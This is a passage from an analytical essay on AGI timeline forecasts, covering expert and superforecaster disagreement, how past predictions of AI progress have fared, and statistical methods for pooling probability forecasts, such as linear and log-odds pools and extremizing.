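In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

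Participants answered again, this time assuming that AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The gap between the groups fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The superforecasters' two answers put a limit on how likely they thought this condition was. If one person held both views, the chance of meeting the condition could be at most:

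0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 44%

With any higher chance, the condition alone would make the acceleration more than 8% likely. So part of the original disagreement may have been about whether AI could soon do month-long projects, rather than what would happen afterwards. People will be able to check fairly soon whether AI can do such projects.

Both groups thought it would mean little if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of shorter, day-long AI research tasks, because many of them expected that by 2027 anyway. They disagreed again about a much stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful.

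These figures come from 18 participants, so they are only suggestive. METR chose the experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science. On some questions, the answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, which is still short of the threefold pace in the pilot study. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the increase. METR ruled out training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power available for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI. If the overall pace has doubled, that leaves a factor of about 1.6 for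 everything else.

Tadepalli also objects to the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working 12 times as fast. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which he finds hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

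That figure probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful to researchers and the answers cover only what newer models have added. But the answers suggest that people give much smaller numbers when asked what they would sacrifice for AI than when asked how much faster it makes them.

### Work that is hard to check

Even a rapid acceleration in AI research might not bring AGI soon if AI learns mainly from tasks whose results a computer can check. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt forecast that AI would succeed at years-long software tasks half the time. At 90% reliability, he expected it to manage only tasks that take hours or days, even when the results are easy to check.

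Good research ideas are much harder to check than software. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre, that a few matter enormously, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, so they may be worst at recognizing the exceptional ideas. Two other researchers said that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is rejecting the bad ones.

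Optimists reply that judgment improves with general ability, whatever the training tasks are. One researcher at an AI company pointed out that until recently models could not rank their own answers, and argued that once they can do this well enough, they can learn what works without waiting for human feedback.

This disagreement, which also separates Mowshowitz's dates from Erdil's, could explain most of the remaining gap. As Tadepalli notes, METR's report on Anthropic does little to settle it because the report covers only AI research.

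### From capability to deployment

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about the effects of those abilities. They asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then for a forecast of the US economy in each case. Two people might both forecast low growth, one because they expect AI to improve slowly and the other because they expect even very capable AI to add little.

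Most of the disagreement among experts about the long-run economy was of the latter kind. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Yet even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

The METR pilot study found an even larger split over AI's effects, based on forecasts of extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but the superforecasters were divided on whether it did. The superforecasters also expected physical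 limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think it will be an exception and transform the world very shortly after it arrives.

Slow deployment should not delay a milestone that depends only on what AI can do. It can delay AGI as the panel defines it, because that definition requires the system to be on sale. Deployment also matters to anyone who thinks, like Erdil, that revenue from wide use has to fund further progress. For other forecasters, it has less effect on the date itself than on how much that date matters.

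### How people come to be in each group

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself. They disagreed about what that would take. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly thought gradual improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, and were more skeptical about explosive growth.

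Several participants attributed the divide to people's experiences at work. They said company researchers watch models improve from the inside, remember earlier objections that proved wrong, and have managers who encourage them to discuss self-improving AI. At universities, in their account, criticism is a sign of competence, and someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot.

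But the incentives and selection that affect company leaders' forecasts apply here too. Academics who believe strongly in rapid progress often leave to join an AI company. To the extent that researchers joined because of beliefs they already held, their employer's inside knowledge explains less of those beliefs.

The interviews can't show how large the divide is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. One author worked out the themes alone, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. Each side also had exceptions. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a company researcher expected gradual change.

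Larger studies find smaller differences between groups. Karger and colleagues report that their five groups differed little compared with the disagreement inside each group, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel differed little between professions. Someone's job is therefore a poor guide to their forecast, although extreme forecasts may still be more common in some groups than in others.

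Selection also affects groups of volunteers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who joined a forecasting survey, mostly after seeing it on X or in an AI newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers and to expect AGI fairly soon. FutureSearch chose its 15 forecasters partly because they publish precise dates and update them, and people who find the subject unimportant rarely do that.

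The pattern dates back at least to the first large surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports answers from 2012 and 2013 on whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years of human-level AI. Participants in conferences on AGI gave a median probability of 90%, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 50%. People who attend a conference on AGI presumably take the idea seriously already, so their agreement adds little evidence for it.

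### Trends and base rates

Forecasters also differ in whether they extend a recent trend or start from a base rate, which is how often or how quickly similar things have happened in the past. Two deliberately crude calculations show how far apart the resulting forecasts can be.

In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over nine more doublings. If the trend continues at three and a half months per doubling, AI will reach that level in early 2029.

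For the base rate, count the 70 years since AI research began in 1956 as 70 failures to produce AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have not happened yet, gives the chance of success within the next m years after n years of failure as:

m / (n + m + 1)

With n = 70, this reaches 50% when m is 71, which gives a median of 2097.

Neither date is a serious forecast. An AI that can complete a year-long software task might still be unable to do most jobs, and the trend might not last. The base rate treats 1960 and 2026 as equally good chances to build AGI, although today's developers have far more computing power and money. Most forecasters use both kinds of evidence. Because the two starting points are almost 70 years apart, a modest difference in how forecasters weight them can move their dates by a decade or more.

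Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues cited historical base rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies when they forecast ordinary growth. The AI Futures Project relies much more on recent trends. Over the past year and a half, trends have predicted AI progress better than base rates have, and Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. But a trend that has held for several years is weak evidence about the next ten, and base rates are most useful when a trend breaks.

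## How accurate the forecasters have been so far

It is too early to score any current AGI forecast. As Sarma and colleagues point out, even people who know AI systems well have no track record of forecasting AGI. But many forecasters also made shorter-term predictions about things like test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries, and some of those can now be checked.

### Predictions since the 1950s

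Some early forecasts of AI progress have already proved wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

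*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, covers 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the study could not show which group was more accurate, but it is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert chose it.

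The wait that experts expect for high-level machine intelligence became about ten years shorter over a decade of surveys, contrary to the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away. In 2012 and 2013, the experts in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave even odds of it arriving by 2040 to 2050. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds by 2047. The samples and definitions differ, but the expected date hardly moved.

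### The tournament's first results

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
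| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. They had to forecast before ChatGPT came out, which made the task harder. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024), from only 21 people, was December 2025. An unreleased Google model reached the gold standard in July 2025.

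The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tons and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only in AI.

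Over all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same. Neither group did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Both methods had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts scored about one standard deviation better than the typical individual, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

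### Todd's comparison, checked against the panel

In October 2026, Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The comparison includes Todd's own forecasts, since Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and joined the expert panel that August. The table adds the panel's published medians.

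| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030. Public: 50% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
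| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030, and it reached that score about four years early.

The sources disagree about the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025. Todd gives 53%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and said the final figure would be at least that high. A reader commented that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. On a set that size, 53% would mean eight. Either score at least matches what the median expert expected for the end of 2030, but with so few problems it is hard to say how far ahead of the forecast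 AI was.

Todd slightly overstates how much forecasters underestimated time horizons. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. Only the public's median forecast was that low. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, just short of the experts' and superforecasters' figures. But most of the increase that panelists expected by December had happened before the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey in May.

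Todd also says superforecasters underestimated AI the most. They did in 2022, but on time horizons in 2026 they expected slightly faster progress than the experts.

The figures for AI at work are less convincing. When panelists made their forecasts, they saw a baseline of 2%, which its researchers later raised to 4.1% for November 2024. Someone who answered 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore predicting that the share would double. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series, the share rose by only about 40%, so the panelists overestimated growth even though their figure was too low. Murphy and colleagues also give a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for the revised baseline, which includes every share compared here.

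Not all forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that in the 2025 survey of volunteers who mostly expected AGI fairly soon, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Participants were also nearly right about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (88%, against 81%).

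The same participants badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

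Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and if progress continues at the same rate, a model at 10% will next reach about 20%, not 12%. Scores can't keep doubling as they get high, because the maximum is 100%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

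### The mathematics forecasts

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast.

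A second Millennium problem was solved two months later. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

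Other forecasters were closer than the surveyed researchers, but still far too late. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, this is about 6% a year:

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

So the typical panelist probably thought a solution by late 2026 was very unlikely. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. The median forecast of the 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. But that question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open for some time after AI has solved a problem.

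Many panelists with low forecasts distrusted the evidence from competitions. A gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. Todd similarly expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

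Forecasters had some warning in the months before September. The Washington Post (2026) reported that in May an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Forecasters who still thought AI could only repeat known techniques should have reconsidered then.

Luck is a poor explanation for the early solution. An event given a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, but AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The researchers were wrong about how soon AI could make original discoveries in mathematics. However, mathematics is unusually suitable for training AI because computers can check a proof line by line. The researchers may have been much less wrong about jobs in which nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

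### How *AI 2027* has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, they compared the actual rate of change with the rate in the scenario. A result of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

They put the overall pace at about 65%, though this figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averages across categories, such as benchmarks or revenue, gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, their range was 70% to 90%.

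Individual predictions varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.
- An AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had this in June.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.
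- METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and there was no sign of this by August.

The pace for uplift was far lower than for the other measures, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original one for the beginning of the scenario. The shortfall in uplift matters more than a missed benchmark because growing uplift makes AI progress accelerate later in the scenario. The grading came before METR's November report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to raise its estimate of how much AI contributes.

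Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That praise is deserved for 2025 and much of 2026, when a forecaster could do well by extending trends and expecting them to speed up a little. The scenario's boldest prediction, that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, is set in 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

### Forecasts that were too fast

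Company leaders made some of the most conspicuous errors in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five of the eleven on its list, and four had failed:

- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
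- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years.

The success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

The site deliberately chooses the loudest claims, so their success rate of one in five probably makes forecasters look less accurate than they are. The site also treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never does. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic: events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That delay matters a lot to someone planning the next product, but it is small compared with the decades between AGI forecasts.

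Hinton's claim included forecasts about both AI's ability and jobs, and the Ledger graded it on jobs. The number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, in the years up to 2023. Even if AI had read scans better than people by 2021, the jobs forecast could still have failed, because radiologists do other work and hospitals adopt new tools slowly.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies that found small effects on overall employment, although one found a significant fall in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

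The forecast about growth holds for the use of AI but not for spending on building it. The economist Jason Furman estimated that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. Data centers add to GDP while companies are building them, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

### From test scores to AGI dates

It is tempting to trust the AGI dates of whoever did best on these questions. But the questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a few trends drive most of the answers. In the tournament, experts gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the evidence in favor of the experts' view of AI would multiply:

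2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be overwhelming. But language models improved faster than expected, and this one surprise raised all four results. If the four results count as a single event, the ratio is closer to 2.5, which is the ratio of the two groups' averages. The right figure is in between, and probably much nearer to 2.5.

People who expect AGI at very different times can also make the same short-range forecasts. In the 2025 survey, participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how quickly benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean for AGI, which no benchmark result can settle.

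AI's benchmark scores may also improve faster than its usefulness. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the best evidence against this, since it has grown faster than either group expected.

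A group can therefore greatly underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and still be right about deployment. The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but their doubts about how fast new technology spreads helped them forecast hydrogen and carbon capture. The panel's definition of AGI covers both performance and sale, so skill at forecasting each matters when predicting when AGI will arrive.

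The panel's error on FrontierMath is a poor basis for correcting its AGI date. Panelists expected AI to take about five years to score 75%, and it passed that score in roughly one. Dividing their 24-year wait for AGI by five would move the date from 2050 to 2031, but this assumes that management and law will follow the same path as a mathematics test. It also counts some of the evidence twice, because the panelists chose 2050 in spring 2026, when they could already see that AI was ahead of their earlier forecasts.

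General forecasting skill may not carry over to distant dates either. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in February superforecasters expected AI to beat them on that forecasting test by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically level with them by July. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones. An AGI date several decades away is a very unusual question, so skill on ForecastBench may not carry over to it.

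The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. A yes will favor the experts by nine to one, but a no will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91), too little to help much in choosing between the two groups.

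## How to combine the forecasts

People must make many decisions before the tournament's 2030 questions resolve. A reader who has several forecasts and no clear reason to trust only one can combine them. The result depends on how the reader makes the forecasts comparable, weights them and averages them.

### The procedure

1. Choose one milestone and one condition, such as AGI in the expert panel's sense, with any deliberate slowdowns included.
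2. Convert every forecast to that milestone and condition.
3. Write down each forecast's chance of arrival by a few set years, such as 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2050.
4. Give each forecast a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Pool the chances for each year.
6. Change the weights, the rule and the least certain inputs one at a time, and see how far the result moves.

It is best to choose the weights before calculating anything, because someone who has already seen the results can easily find reasons for the weights that give the date they prefer.

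Converting the forecasts takes the most judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The reader wants the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and thinks AGI has a 70% chance of following within three years, 60% within two and 40% within one. The chance of AGI by then is about:

0.50 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.51

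So an 80% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher by 2029 becomes roughly a 51% chance of AGI by 2030. Forecasts that assume no slowdown and the expert panel's conditional date need a similar adjustment.

Many forecasters publish only a median and quartiles. Drawing straight lines between those points is usually good enough, but the reader has to guess the probabilities outside them. The expert panel's lower quartile is 2039, for example, so any probability for 2030 depends on a guess about the shape of the curve before 2039.

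### Three forecasts and four rules

The following figures are made up for illustration. They loosely resemble the forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model, the Metaculus crowd and the expert panel, once those are converted to the same milestone.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term model | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 2028 |
| Crowd | 35% | 60% | 72% | 85% | 2033 |
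| Panel | 6% | 13% | 21% | 40% | 2057 |

In the formulas below, wᵢ is the weight of forecast i, Pᵢ is the chance of arrival by a given year under that forecast, and Tᵢ is the year in which that chance reaches a given level.

A linear pool averages the probabilities:

P = Σ wᵢPᵢ

With equal weights, the chance by 2030 is (70% + 35% + 6%) / 3 = 37%.

A log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are P / (1 − P):

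log[P / (1 − P)] = Σ wᵢ log[Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)]

With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The three forecasts give odds of 2.33, 0.54 and 0.064 by 2030. Their geometric mean is 0.43, or a probability of 30%.

Averaging years combines the dates at which the forecasts reach the same probability:

T = Σ wᵢTᵢ

At 50%, this is (2028 + 2033 + 2057) / 3 ≈ 2039. Statisticians call the method quantile averaging.

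A median of medians puts the medians in order and takes the middle one:

T = median(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Here it is 2033.

| Rule and weights | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal | 37% | 53% | 61% | 73% | About 2034 |
| Log-odds pool, equal | 30% | 52% | 65% | 81% | About 2035 |
| Averaging years, equal | Below 21% | – | – | – | 2039 |
| Median | 35% | 60% | 72% | 85% | 2033 |
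| Linear pool, 3:2:1 in favor of the model | 48% | 65% | 73% | 83% | About 2031 |
| Linear pool, 1:2:3 in favor of the panel | 26% | 41% | 50% | 64% | About 2040 |

The linear and log-odds medians are less than half a year apart, but the chances by 2030 differ by seven percentage points. Averaging years gives a still lower chance of early arrival. The panel doesn't reach 21% until 2040, and the other forecasts can't reach it before the start of 2027, so the average of the three dates is at least:

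(2027 + 2027 + 2040) / 3 ≈ 2031

The combined chance by 2030 must therefore be below 21%.

With only three forecasts, the median is just the crowd's date, 2033, and it would stay the same if the panel's date were 2150. The median makes more sense for a large group, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that it is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Adamczewski notes that taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities, so the reader doesn't have to choose between them.

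### When to average probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different, calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated.

The average is too cautious because it doesn't add up the forecasters' evidence. Suppose that five people start from even odds, and each has separate evidence that raises the chance to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Someone who knew all five pieces of evidence would have odds of:

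1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

That is a probability of 88%, but the linear pool stays at 60%. Ranjan and Gneiting correct this by passing the average through an adjustable curve. But choosing the curve requires past forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for AGI.

Linear pools have nevertheless worked well in many fields. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, offer an explanation: pooling tends to widen the spread of a forecast, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. The variance of an equally weighted linear pool is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If two forecasters have means of 2030 and 2050 and each has a standard deviation of three years, the pool's standard deviation is:

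√(3² + 10²) ≈ 10.4 years

AGI forecasts probably need some of this widening, since both Cotra's 2020 model and the AI Futures Project's August model gave very little probability to outcomes that later seemed likely. But *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* warns that linear pools become more underconfident as the forecasters' means move apart, and the forecast AGI dates are decades apart. It recommends removing the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, but with three forecasts, that would again leave only the crowd's.

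A linear pool also has a useful guarantee. Its squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the forecasts in it, whatever happens:

| Outcome | Average squared error of the three forecasts | Squared error of the linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2030 | 0.465 | 0.397 |
| AGI does not arrive by 2030 | 0.205 | 0.137 |

In both cases the pool is better by 0.068, the variance of the three probabilities. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) treats this effect more generally. All else equal, more disagreement between forecasts improves the pool's score, though it also makes a pool of calibrated forecasts more underconfident.

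The best of the three forecasts will still beat the pool. The best forecast is the near-term model in the table's first case and the panel in the second. The pool is for readers who can't tell in advance which forecast will be best.

### When to average log odds

Averaging log odds has done well in experiments on forecasts of world events. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested such a rule on 69 geopolitical events with over 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several widely used methods. It takes the average log odds and multiplies them by a number, a:

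log[P / (1 − P)] = a × average of log[Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)]

Any value of a above 1 pushes the result further from 50%, which statisticians call extremizing. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online explanation of the method, points out that the formula scored better than the mean and the median even though the real forecasts did not fit its statistical assumptions. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner, 2014) corrected the individual forecasts before averaging their log odds, which improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging.

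*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the adjustment can help. One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale pull an average of probabilities towards 50%. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but dozens of points too low. Averaging log odds largely avoids this bias.

The other reason applies to every pooling rule. Forecasters know they are missing information, so they sensibly stay closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests. If other members of the group have the missing information, the combined forecast should be more confident than any one member's.

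Baron and colleagues estimated how much adjustment worked best on 80 two-option questions from a forecasting study with nearly 2,000 participants. The lower the Brier score, the better:

| Forecasters | Best value of a for the mean | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Others | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |

The experts needed less extremizing, presumably because each already had more of the available information. People who share information with each other should also need less. Less is also appropriate when nobody could obtain the missing facts. In later work, the researchers found cases in which the best extremizing factor was below 1, because the forecasts were already too extreme.

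In the worked example, extremizing with a = 2 would leave the log-odds pool's median unchanged, since a probability of 50% has log odds of zero. But it would lower the chance by 2030 from 30% to 16% and raise the chance by 2050 from 81% to 95%.

AGI forecasts are a poor case for extremizing. Most forecasters use the same public evidence, and nobody can yet know whether governments will slow AI down or investors will lose interest. There is also no set of past AGI forecasts from which to estimate how much to extremize.

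Even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, recommend moving the average away from the prior, which is the probability a person would give before hearing any expert. For AGI by 2030, a prior of 50% makes little sense. Laplace's rule, applied to 70 years of failure, gives about 5% for the next four years. Now suppose that the reader increases the distance between the prior and the linear pool's 37% by a fifth:

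- With a prior of 5%, the result is 5 + 1.2 × 32 ≈ 43%.
- With a prior of 50%, the result is 50 − 1.2 × 13 ≈ 34%.

So a reader who extremizes away from 50% out of habit may move the forecast in the wrong direction.

The log-odds pool is also very sensitive to small probabilities. In an example from Adamczewski, one expert gives 10% and the other lowers their forecast from 1% to 0.1%. The linear pool barely moves, from 5.5% to about 5%, while the log-odds pool falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity helps if the second expert has good reasons for 0.1% and hurts if they are overconfident. When someone gives exactly 0%, the log-odds pool becomes 0% whatever everyone else thinks. Adamczewski could not use the method on the AI Impacts survey because so many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

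The worked example has the same problem. The panel's 6% by 2030 is its least certain figure, because 2030 is well before the panel's lower quartile. Changing the 6% to 1% lowers the linear pool only from 37% to 35%, but the log-odds pool from 30% to 19%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against the method, objects that the pooled probabilities may not add up. The three illustrative forecasts show how this affects dates:

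| Period | Model | Crowd | Panel | Log-odds pool |
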